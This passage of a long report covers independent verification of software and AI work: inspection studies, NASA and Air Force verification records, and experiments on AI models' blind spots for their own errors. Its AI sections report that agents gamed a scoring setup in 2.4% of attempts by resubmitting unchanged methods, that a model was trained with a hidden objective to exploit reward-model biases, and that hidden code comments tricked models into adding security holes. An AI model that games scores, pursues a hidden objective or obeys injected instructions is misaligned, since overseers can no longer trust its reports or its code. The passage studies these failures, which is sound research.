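Repair between inspections brought no reliable gain. Across the whole project, pairs of reviewers found more defects per thousand lines when the author made repairs between the two inspections. But all of those inspections took place in the earlier part of the project, when inspections of every kind found more defects. The median was 18 per thousand lines in the first phase and 10 in the second. Among inspections from the same period, the advantage disappeared.

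When each team had two reviewers and authors made repairs between the two teams' searches, the inspection meetings typically took 20 working days to complete, about twice as long as under the other arrangements. Authors complained that this doubled their work, and the project dropped the requirement for repairs between searches early. Only nine of the 88 inspections therefore included such repairs, and only four of those used two reviewers per team. A moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed in so few inspections.

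The author made the repairs under both arrangements, so the experiment varied when repairs happened, not who made them. It can't show whether people become worse at finding flaws when they also have to fix them. It suggests that a combined team gains little from stopping to repair when flaws are plentiful and its searchers rarely find the same ones. Two red teams that start with the same well-known attacks on a chatbot would find the same flaws far more often, so a repair between their searches might be worth the delay. A search after the repair can also catch flaws in the repair.

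Porter and colleagues sorted the issues recorded at the meetings using the code authors' repair forms and interviews with them, reasoning that authors understand an issue better once they have tried to repair it. Only 18% of the issues counted as true defects. Another 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% led to no change. Sorting issues this way is sensible, but it also lets the fixer influence what counts as a flaw. An author in a hurry could dismiss a real defect as a false alarm, which would remove it from both the defect count and the repair list.

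### Blind spot, second pair of eyes or extra effort

When a company brings in an outsider and more flaws turn up, there are at least three possible reasons. The developers may have had a blind spot about their own work. A second person may have noticed things the first one missed, regardless of who built the product. Or the company may have paid for more hours of searching. The table uses invented results for a chatbot with 100 flaws to show how an experiment could tell these reasons apart.

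| Who searches | Hours | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| A developer who wrote the chatbot's instructions | 10 | 40 |
| The same developer | 20 | 50 |
| Two developers who wrote the instructions together | 10 each | 60 |
| One of those developers and an outsider | 10 each | 68 |

With ten more hours, the developer finds 10 more flaws. A co-author given those hours instead finds 20 more, and an outsider finds 28 more. A study that compared only the first and last rows would credit the outsider with all 28, although only 8 come from using an outsider rather than a co-author. That 8 is a net figure, because the outsider gains from a fresh view but loses from knowing less about the product.

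Trouche and colleagues come closest to isolating a blind spot for one's own errors. The same person judged the same argument, so no second reviewer was involved, and their second experiment showed that looking again didn't help people who still knew the argument was their own. But participants judged short arguments about logic problems, which is a different task from searching a large product for flaws that nobody has pointed out.

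In the Lucent inspections, two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two, even though they spent significantly more hours. Two reviewers who worked as separate one-person teams also found no more than two who worked together. These results can't show how much authors miss in their own code, because adding a second person also added hours, and the author was never the only one searching.

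For a company with a limited budget, the three explanations lead to different decisions. If the problem is effort, the developers need another week. If the problem is that nobody else has checked the work, a colleague from the same team can do it and will already know the product. The company needs somebody from outside the team only if the whole team shares a blind spot. The Virginia Tech experiment comes closest of the software experiments to comparing the last two rows of the table, and it had one group in each.

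## Experiments on whether AI models miss their own errors

AI models now write software, look for faults in it and repair them, so the same model can be both author and reviewer. Experimenters can control authorship more tightly with models than with people. They can put the same sentence in either the model's own reply or a user's message, and they don't have to exclude half their participants for noticing the switch.

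### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how often language models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error from someone else. In one test, the model must add 1 and 1. In one version, the model's reply already begins "The answer is 3", and the model continues it. In the other, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer, and the model starts a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model stops after the wrong answer in the first version, but in the second it explains that the sum is 2.

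The 2,047 tests ranged from trivial questions like this one to long mathematical solutions with mistakes that models had really made. Tsui counted how often each model still reached the right final answer, and then calculated

blind spot = 1 − (share right after the model's own error) ÷ (share right after the user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that anyone can download. At that average, a model that recovers from 60 of 100 errors in users' messages would recover from only about 21 of the same errors in its own replies. Because the errors are identical, a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

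Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% on average. Tsui also cut one model's blind spot by 76% by giving it extra training on 5,306 worked answers, many of which included mistakes and their corrections. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. In the standard collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical answer contains 30 such words in one collection of reasoning models' answers and 170 in another.

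The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted. Tsui also took errors that models had made and not corrected in their own answers, and presented them to the same models as a user's errors. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. A chatbot that has never learned that two medicines interact won't spot the danger in a dosing timetable, whether the timetable is its own or a user's.

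Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar test on nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They left a wrong claim in the model's working and asked the model to audit it. In some trials they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the model's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly raised the share of trials in which the model named and rejected the claim. In those ten, the best label added 23 to 93 percentage points, though each combination had only 30 trials. Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, but when the researchers repeated it without a label for one model, this produced only part of the gain.

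Relabelling exposed errors but did not improve the final answers, because the models often reached the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. This does little harm to a user who only wants the answer, but if a finder works around a flaw without reporting it, the fixer has nothing to act on.

### A new context

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate their own work more highly in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one. In one test, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) and rated how likely these were to be correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the researchers had pasted the patch.

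In a new context, a working patch would get a higher rating than a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The model also gave higher ratings in these cases, mostly to broken patches. In another test, the researchers hid comments in the code that tricked models into adding security holes. In one version, a model reviewing its own patch in the original conversation was five times as likely to approve it.

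Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. In the experiment with disguised arguments, people rejected their own because they thought someone else had written them, but for models, where the text appears in the conversation matters far more than who is named as its author. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably make it stricter about its own code either, although Tsui had found little blind spot in reasoning models.

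The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when models rated code they had not written. A developer who tests an AI reviewer on a fixed set of other people's code could therefore conclude that it works well and then use it to review code it wrote itself. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long tasks is unknown.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from a new context. Claude Opus 4.6 searched for errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had written, each with five planted errors. Its score combined the share of errors it found with the share of its reports that matched a planted error. Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. A second search in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than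 a search in a new one.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate one patch, whereas Song asked for a search, and rating too leniently is a different problem from overlooking errors. Claude also hadn't made the errors in Song's experiment during the conversation under review, so it had less of its own work to defend.

Models can also introduce new errors when they review their own judgments. *SIRIS* (2026) had 13 recent models judge whether a computer simulation's recommendations still held when the simulation contained errors, and then review those judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 judgments but changed 10 correct ones to wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong, a net gain of only two.

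A new context doesn't hide a model's writing style. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that leading models recognised and favoured their own writing. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises their finding that the bias grew with the ability to recognise it. Later work questioned how to measure this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a model which gives itself the top mark may have written the best answer. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, models' marks for their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' marks to 90% above them.

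*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most AI judges still favoured their own answers when marking against a checklist of objective requirements. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced this bias.

### A judge with its own instructions

Developers can also separate writing from checking. In AgentCoder, a 2023 system, one AI *agent* (a model that carries out a task in steps) wrote a program and another wrote the tests without seeing the code, so that the tests would not repeat the program's mistakes.

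In March 2026, Anthropic published an account by the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, who had found that Claude agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Rajasekaran split the job among three agents. The first expanded a short request into a plan, and the second built the application. The third clicked through the application in a browser as a customer would and sent the builder a list of faults.

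The separate judge was still too lenient. In early runs it found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also checked only obvious features, so it missed subtler faults. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. The judge's verdicts became reasonable after several rounds of this, which was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

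In one comparison, a single agent and the three-agent team each built a program for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The team's program produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This was only one example, and the team had a planner and a much larger budget as well as a judge, so the comparison can't show how much the judge contributed.

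The judge's usefulness also depended on the model. When Rajasekaran moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the builder could handle more tasks reliably alone, and the judge became unnecessary for those. It still helped with harder work. In a browser-based music studio, the judge found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

Giving a model different instructions can also make its mistakes less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn programming tasks into formal specifications, which state mathematically what a program must do. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. When the two were in different languages, the rate fell slightly on the first set, to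 21.9%, and by nearly half on the second, to 5.7%.

### When a second model makes the same mistakes

A different model may contain information that the first one lacks, but both were probably trained on many of the same web pages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. With 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them.

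Shared errors matter when one model grades another, because the judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each one overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. Each also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

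Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

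If two models agree on 80% of questions and their accuracy alone would make them agree on 60%, their similarity score is 0.5. A score of zero means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

Nine AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

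Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models, counting only pairs from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which is evidence against the explanation that capable models fail only on questions that are hard for everyone. The study shows a correlation on multiple-choice tests, and the researchers caution that they haven't shown that similarity causes the favouritism.

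Newer studies of forecasting also find shared errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model, and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.68, and to about 2.2 at 0.40. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data.

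*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's anti-missile experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. The programs differed in the model, agent software and programming language used, and each ran on a million random cases. Single programs failed an average of 387 times, while groups of three that voted on each answer failed 131 times. Voting cut failures to about a third, compared with a seventeenth for the students' programs in the original experiment. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and an AI tester that misreads those parts in the same way as the AI programmer will approve the faulty program.

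Song's planted errors allow a more direct test of whether adding a second model helps find flaws. Two searches by Claude, in separate new contexts, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one search by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But that may be because GPT-5.4 was better at finding errors. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, two searches by GPT-5.4 found 52%, and the mixed pair's small lead over them could be chance.

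The scoring may also have understated Claude's results. A program matched each report to the planted errors partly by comparing its words with a description in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that round were in English. The 56.7% was also the best result among several mixed pairs, the lowest of which was 44.7%.

The overlap between the mixed pair's findings can mislead a developer about how many errors remain. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. If their misses had been unrelated, both models would have missed about 36% of the errors, but both missed 43%. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102 errors. The pair had found 85, so a developer using the formula would expect 17 more, but 65 remained.

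### Who chose the flaws and who scored the fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents as fixers. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception and *sycophancy*, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and submitted the model for scoring.

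The human researchers chose the ten failures and the *benchmarks*, or standard sets of tests, that measured each one. A separate evaluator ran the tests and returned the scores. The agents knew the names of most of the benchmarks but never saw the questions. For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On the hidden benchmarks for all ten failures, models trained with the agents' top-scoring method did better than the untrained model. When the agents had only one benchmark to work towards, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

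Some of the scoring used fixed rules and some relied on another language model. A copy of Opus 4.8, the model the agents themselves ran on, read each method's code before it ran to check for forbidden data. Afterwards, a monitor searched the records for cheating and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The reviewer had a new context and different instructions from the agents, but the 2.4% would still leave out any kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 tends not to recognise.

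The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the released version, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that audit throughout.

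These fixers started from a list of known flaws and a way to score each one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research on making AI systems behave as intended has no comparable way to score results, and that AI agents doing it could make errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers could then be confident in an unsafe system. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their results may not extend to such research.

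In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind auditing game to test whether people could find a flaw in a model without being told what it was. One team trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known biases in the automatic scoring systems that developers use in training. Four other teams then investigated the model, and three discovered the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

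One team's failure is weak evidence about the effect of access. The game also couldn't compare outsiders with insiders, because the people who trained the model already knew the answer.

### Four degrees of separation

A developer that uses one AI model to check another can separate the two models to different degrees. The table shows four degrees of separation for the medical chatbot.

| Separation | Who checks the dosing timetable | What author and checker still share |
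|---|---|---|
| New context | The same model, in a fresh conversation | Knowledge, habits and instructions |
| Different prompt | The same model, told to look for danger as a suspicious pharmacist would | Knowledge and most habits |
| Different model | Another of the developer's models | Much of the training data, and the developer's idea of a safe answer |
| Different developer | A rival company's model | The public text that both learned from, and any mistake in the written rules |

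Starting a new context takes almost no effort, and the findings of Khullar and colleagues make it hard to justify letting a model approve its own output in the conversation that produced it. Using a different prompt takes more work, mostly because someone has to read the checker's verdicts and correct its instructions, and neither change can supply a medical fact that the model never learned.

A second model can supply the missing fact, but only if it is good enough. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from another developer, scored between 24% and 27%, no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The best reviewer may also depend on the material. Claude in a new context scored highest on programs, but all the outside models did better than Claude on tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences were larger than would be expected by chance.

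Switching to a model from another developer reduces shared errors less than one might expect. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on one set of questions, and 7 points more often on the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers may overstate how varied a group of models is.

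This creates a gap in the engineering definitions of independence. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two organisations could have full technical, managerial and financial independence under IEEE's standard and still license the same model. An outside auditor with its own budget and its own staff might then send the chatbot's answers to a copy of the chatbot. Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of author and checker:

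ratio = (share of the author's own flaws that the checker misses) ÷ (share of separately planted flaws that it misses)

Suppose the checker misses 30% of the dangerous answers that pharmacists planted but 60% of those the chatbot produced itself. The ratio is 2, so the checker is twice as likely to miss a flaw when it comes from the chatbot. A ratio of 1 would mean the source makes no difference. Ghanem proposes this ratio but hasn't measured it in working systems. A developer or an auditor could measure it with a few hundred test answers, but the planted flaws would have to be about as hard to spot as the chatbot's own. Otherwise, the ratio would partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

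For some flaws, the most independent checker is a simple program rather than a language model. For example, a program that looks up every pair of medicines in an interaction database will flag a listed pair whether or not the user mentions a doctor. It will miss any pair the database lacks, and it can't judge whether a rule against giving dosing times protects patients or leaves them to guess.

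## What independent verification found in large software projects

Most of these experiments used small tasks, but NASA and the US Air Force have hired independent verifiers for programs that took years to write, including some whose failure could have killed a crew. The records show what the verifiers cost and what they reported, though the people who compiled them often had a stake in the result.

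### Two satellite projects with verifiers and two without

The Software Engineering Laboratory, a research group that included NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), recorded the hours and errors on CSC's projects. These projects produced ground-support software for satellites and averaged eight staff-years and 57,000 lines of code. The Laboratory used verifiers on two projects that began in October 1979 and compared them with two similar projects from 1978 that had none. The verifiers checked the requirements and design, ran their own system tests and reported every problem they found, but did not fix the problems themselves.

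Page presented the results in *Methodology Evaluation* at a NASA workshop in 1981. The Laboratory hoped that the verifiers would catch errors sooner, when they are cheaper to fix. They clearly did so for errors in the requirements. Among the errors recorded from the start of coding, the share that came from the requirements was 84% to 90% lower than on the earlier projects, and the developers had few late surprises. Most other measures barely changed.

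| | Two earlier projects | Two projects with verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Design errors that involved several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
| Errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Errors found once the software was in use | 3.4% and 5.3% | 5.0% and 6.9% |
| Relative cost of fixing errors after acceptance testing began | 2.78 and 2.76 | 2.88 and 2.76 |

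The first row gives shares of all design errors, and the next two give shares of all errors. The last row divides late errors' share of the repair effort by their share of the errors. Late errors took nearly three times their proportional share of the effort on all four projects.

The third row comes closest to a detection rate. The projects with verifiers caught 93% to 95% of their known errors before the software went into use, while the earlier projects without verifiers caught 95% to 97%. Even this comparison slightly favours the verified projects, because their software had been in use for only five or six months, compared with 25 and 14 months for the others. Any errors found later would lower their percentages.

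The verified projects cost about 85% more per line of code than the earlier ones, but the earlier ones seem to have been unusually cheap. Developers on the verified projects spent 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, compared with an average of 1.7 for 12 projects of this kind. Including the verifiers' time, the total was about 2.6, roughly 50% above the average. Page blames the lost productivity partly on dealing with the verifiers and partly on other problems.

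Page worked for CSC, which supplied both the developers and the verifiers. The firm had no obvious reason to make verification look bad, though its developers may have been glad to share the blame for an overrun. The verifiers worked in a different part of the same company, so they were only partly independent by IEEE's definitions. Page admits that this was the group's first attempt and that it made many mistakes.

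Four projects are too few to separate the effect of verifiers from ordinary differences between projects. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process*, the two-group experiment that NASA's Langley centre funded, has the same weakness and had the opposite result. The Laboratory's results are still useful because they include projects without verifiers and cover all four after they went into use.

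### Four Air Force projects with a better result

Also in 1981, J. W. Radatz reported on four projects for the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. *Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989) summarises the findings. The programs handled tasks such as missile tracking and ranged from 90,000 to 176,000 lines. Each project had five to 12 verifiers. In all, they reported 1,259 discrepancies and caught between 50% and 89% of the errors before development testing began.

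Radatz estimated how much the projects saved by catching errors early. The savings were 92% to 180% of the cost of verification on the two projects where verifiers started at the requirements stage, and 20% to 28% on the two where they joined later.

These estimates are hard to check. Radatz put the programmer time saved at between 1.3 and 6.1 hours per error. Even at the higher figure, finding all 1,259 discrepancies would have saved about 7,700 hours, or roughly four staff-years, which a team of five verifiers would use in less than a year. The larger savings must therefore include something else, probably an estimate of what the errors would have cost if found later.

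The error rate that Wallace and Fujii give, 5.5 per thousand lines, is also puzzling. It is more than twice the 2.3 they report for the Laboratory's verifiers. But four programs in that size range contain at least 446,000 lines, so 1,259 discrepancies come to at most 2.8 per thousand. Radatz may have counted only the lines that the verifiers examined. If not, the two groups of verifiers found errors at similar rates.

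Radatz and Fujii worked for Logicon, a defence contractor that sold independent verification, and Wallace worked for the US government's standards institute. Wallace and Fujii's summary lists drawbacks of verification, such as extra meetings and time spent on invalid reports, but concludes that the benefits of early detection outweigh them. It also says the Laboratory's study covered three projects, although Page describes two.

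### The Space Shuttle's verifiers

After the Challenger accident in 1986, outside reviewers told NASA to have its Shuttle software checked independently. NASA gave the job to a company called Intermetrics in 1988. By 1992, the contract employed 24 people and cost $3.2 million a year. The Shuttle programme office wanted to end it, arguing that the developers' own checks were now good enough.

The National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992) advised NASA to keep the independent verifiers. They had written or prompted 37 error reports since 1988. Twelve described errors of the highest severity, which could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew.

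Four of those 12 involved how IBM's main flight software worked with Rockwell's backup software. One could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have killed the crew if they had needed the backup software during a launch abort. Each developer had reason to concentrate on its own program, while the verifiers were assigned to examine how the programs worked together. A NASA team with the same assignment might have found these errors too, so the finding supports having someone examine the whole system at least as much as it supports independence.

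The Council's committee was not paid per error, but one of its ten members was Fujii of Logicon. NASA had also told the committee not to judge how well Intermetrics performed, which the committee found difficult because the case for verification depended partly on the verifiers' skill. The most persuasive testimony came from the Shuttle office, which agreed that the verifiers had been valuable even though it wanted to stop paying them.

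*A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined Intermetrics' independent verification of a system that updated the Shuttle's launch settings on the day of launch. It counted 695 errors recorded in 100 of the verifiers' reports. Only five of the system's nine components had gone through the usual stages of development, with documents for the verifiers to check at each stage.

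| Stage at which the verifiers found the error | Five components with full documents | Four components without |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 50 | 57 |
| Design | 99 | 76 |
| Coding | 21 | 374 |
| Integration and system testing | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 170 | 525 |

The verifiers found 88% of their errors before coding in the first group and 25% in the second. Neal and colleagues concluded that verification had reduced the system's lifetime cost, but they had no cost data and relied on earlier studies that found late repairs more expensive. They also didn't know how severe the errors were or how many the developers had found. The comparison mainly shows that giving verifiers something to read earlier helps them find errors sooner.

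Neal and colleagues also took the small number of errors found in system testing as a sign that few remained. It could equally mean that the verifiers missed some, and the project did not track errors after the system went into use. Intermetrics had a clear stake in the findings. Its staff wrote the reports, its manager assigned each one to a stage, and McCaugherty worked there. NASA paid for part of the research.

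*The Role of Independent Verification and Validation* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2001) gives a fuller count for the Shuttle's flight software, covering the issue reports that the verifiers tracked from 1988 to mid-1999.

| Severity | What the problem could do | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cause an explosion, loss of control or a similar hazard | 18 |
| 2 | Stop the mission from meeting its objectives | 4 |
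| 3 | Affect something the crew can see, without endangering them or the mission | 134 |
| 4 | Break a requirement in a minor way that the crew can't see | 380 |
| 5 | Breach a programming standard or make maintenance harder | 237 |
| Total | | 773 |

Only 3% of the reports fell into the two most serious classes. About a third concerned documentation, and some did not describe errors. Of the 773 reports, 319 were still open, a few of them after more than 3,000 days. NASA deliberately left many minor problems alone because editing a working module can introduce a new error. It usually waited to fix them until it had to change the module for another reason.

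Zelkowitz and Rus say that far fewer defects slipped through than before 1988. But they had no comparable software built without verifiers, and the developers had also gained a decade of experience. NASA's verification centre funded their study and helped supply the data.

### Why the records disagree

The Laboratory's projects were small. Wallace and Fujii point out that the largest was just over half the size of Radatz's smallest. On a team of about five people, the developers can settle most misunderstandings by talking, while a separate group adds meetings and paperwork. Page expected verification to pay for itself on ground software once a project reached 10 to 12 staff-years, and on flight software, which has to be more reliable, at five or six.

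The severity of a failure matters as well. At the Laboratory's usual error rate, an average project reached its users with about 30 errors. If verifiers had halved that number, they would have used about 16 staff-months to remove 15 errors, or roughly a month per error. That may be too much effort for a program that engineers can correct from the ground. For the Shuttle, the Council compared the $3.2 million annual cost of verification with the $2 billion price of a replacement orbiter. At those prices, verification would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of losing an orbiter by 0.16 percentage points, even before counting the lives of the crew.

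Radatz's figures suggest that verifiers should join early, but an early start doesn't guarantee better software. The Laboratory's verifiers were already checking requirements and designs, and the finished software was no better. *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) describes how early work can be wasted when the requirements are still changing. Verifiers on the Space Station programme turned a confusing set of written requirements into tables and checked them with a software tool. They found that the requirements sometimes called for two different responses to the same fault. Then they learned that the developers were already rewriting that section, so they put off the rest of their analysis.

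The quality of the developers' own testing also affects what verifiers can add. IBM and Rockwell had mature processes, with separate internal verification teams, so Intermetrics was looking for errors those teams had missed. It produced only 37 error reports in about four years on some 590,000 lines of code, but a third of them described potentially fatal errors. If a developer tests poorly, verifiers can find an impressive number of errors that better testing would have caught more cheaply.

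Finally, the studies used different standards of success. The Laboratory asked whether verified projects ended up cheaper or more reliable than unverified ones. Radatz, like Neal and colleagues, estimated the value of the verifiers' own findings. By that method, the Laboratory could have called its experiment a success, citing 2.3 errors per thousand lines and a large drop in late requirements errors.

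### Why a count of issues is not a detection rate

The number and severity of reported problems depend on what a study counts. Neal and colleagues could have reported 100 problems or 695, depending on whether they counted reports or errors. On the Shuttle's flight software, about 32% of the error reports that the Council counted had the highest severity, compared with 2% of the issue reports that Zelkowitz and Rus counted. The two counts cover different periods, but much of the gap probably comes from the type of report. The verifiers could open an issue report for a typing mistake, while a formal error report usually meant something more serious.

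Severity ratings can also mislead, because they can reflect how an error is fixed more than how dangerous it is. Intermetrics found that programmers had used parts of memory addresses reserved for the processor, which could have sent the program to an unknown location. NASA put these errors in the two lowest severity classes because it could resolve them by changing documents and software that wasn't used in flight.

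Calculating a detection rate also requires the number of flaws that the verifiers missed. In May 1992, the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour nearly had to abandon a satellite rescue when the software failed to calculate the engine firings needed to reach the satellite. A recent update had introduced the error while Intermetrics was under contract. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the verifiers concentrated on launch and landing, so this error was probably outside their assignment. A count of the flaws they found doesn't include it. The Shuttle's accident record doesn't provide the number of missed flaws either, since a failed seal destroyed Challenger and the Columbia inquiry blamed a piece of foam.

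When the total number of errors in a program is unknown, finding many of them could mean that the search was better or that the program was worse. One of the Laboratory's verified projects had 10.6 errors per thousand lines before acceptance testing, compared with 7.9 for an earlier project. Page took the higher rate as a warning that the program was worse, and the program later had more errors in use, about 0.9 per thousand lines compared with 0.3 for the earlier project.

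Even an accurate detection rate doesn't show what the developers would have missed. Suppose the medical chatbot has 100 flaws and independent verifiers find 40 of them, a detection rate of 40%. If the developers' later tests would have caught 30 of those 40, the verifiers kept only ten flaws from reaching patients. Finding the other 30 sooner may have saved money, but it didn't make the chatbot safer for patients.

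The Shuttle record contains some evidence that the verifiers found flaws the developers had missed. Of the 22 most serious issues that Zelkowitz and Rus list, 10 were in code that the developers had already finished checking, from releases that predated the verifiers' work. The verifiers found the other 12 while the developers were still working, so the developers might have found some of them a few weeks later.

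Counts of reported flaws can also understate what verifiers contribute. Easterbrook, who worked at NASA's verification centre, says a verifier who suspects a mistake may phone the person who wrote the requirement, and the two fix it together without filing a report. Developers may also test more carefully to catch errors before the verifiers do. The Council heard the same from the Air Force, and it considered the constant exchange between developers and verifiers more valuable than the number of discrepancies. If verifiers have this effect, they could report fewer flaws as the software improves, and a company that paid them per flaw would be penalising them for their influence on the developers.

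Easterbrook wrote that there was no generally accepted way to measure how well a particular verification contract worked, and that earlier studies of the savings had serious methodological problems. Comparing parts of the same program could have helped. The Shuttle's verifiers covered 15 functions in 1988 but only six from 1992. Errors later found in the nine dropped functions could have shown what the developers missed without outside help. The comparison would have been imperfect, because NASA had reason to keep the verifiers on the most critical functions. A developer with many components could avoid that problem by randomly choosing which ones get verifiers, then counting the flaws that users find in each group after release.

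## Who finds flaws in software companies, and whose reports get fixed

Ordinary software companies rarely have NASA's reasons for hiring independent verifiers. Their staff find many flaws while doing other work and enter them in a shared database, which records who reported each flaw and whether anyone fixed it. These records can show how a flaw's chance of being fixed varies with who reported it.

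### Three companies' defect reports

Three researchers analysed 2008 defect reports from three medium-sized companies, which they called A, B and C, and interviewed the people who managed and did the testing. The companies sold software to engineering firms, and each had been developing its product for at least ten years. Company C made design software, so a fault in it could lead a customer to design something dangerous.

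Only company A had its own testing group, which tested the main version of the product once a month. Company B had considered hiring testers but decided that good testing depended more on knowing the product and its customers. Its developers wrote the test cases, and other people ran them, preferably staff who dealt with customers. Company C's quality manager could ask anyone in the department to test, and the company had also hired two outside testing consultants for a few months.

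At all three companies, people whose main job was not testing found a considerable share of the flaws. Company A's testers typically reported the most per person, but its project engineers and similar staff reported nearly as many. At company B, customers reported the most flaws, followed by developers. At company C, managers were among the most active reporters.

Sales staff and consultants at companies B and C found many flaws while preparing to demonstrate a new version, because they tried to use it as a customer would. Company C turned this into a method by having a colleague who represents the customer demonstrate the work to the developers. Normally the developers would give the demonstration and could hide problems. The maker of the medical chatbot could do the same as Company C by asking a nurse to lead the demonstration.

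The counts leave out most flaws that developers found while writing code, because developers usually fixed these at once without reporting them. The table shows what share of the reported flaws the companies had fixed by early 2009.

| Who reported the flaw | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 78% | 82% | 57% |
| Specialist testers | 58% | No testers | 36% |

At company A, about 10 of every 17 reports from testers led to repairs, compared with about 10 of every 13 from developers. At company C, the figures were about 10 of every 28 reports from consultants and about 10 of every 18 from developers. The consultants had left about eight months before the researchers collected the data, so the company had had plenty of time to act on their reports.

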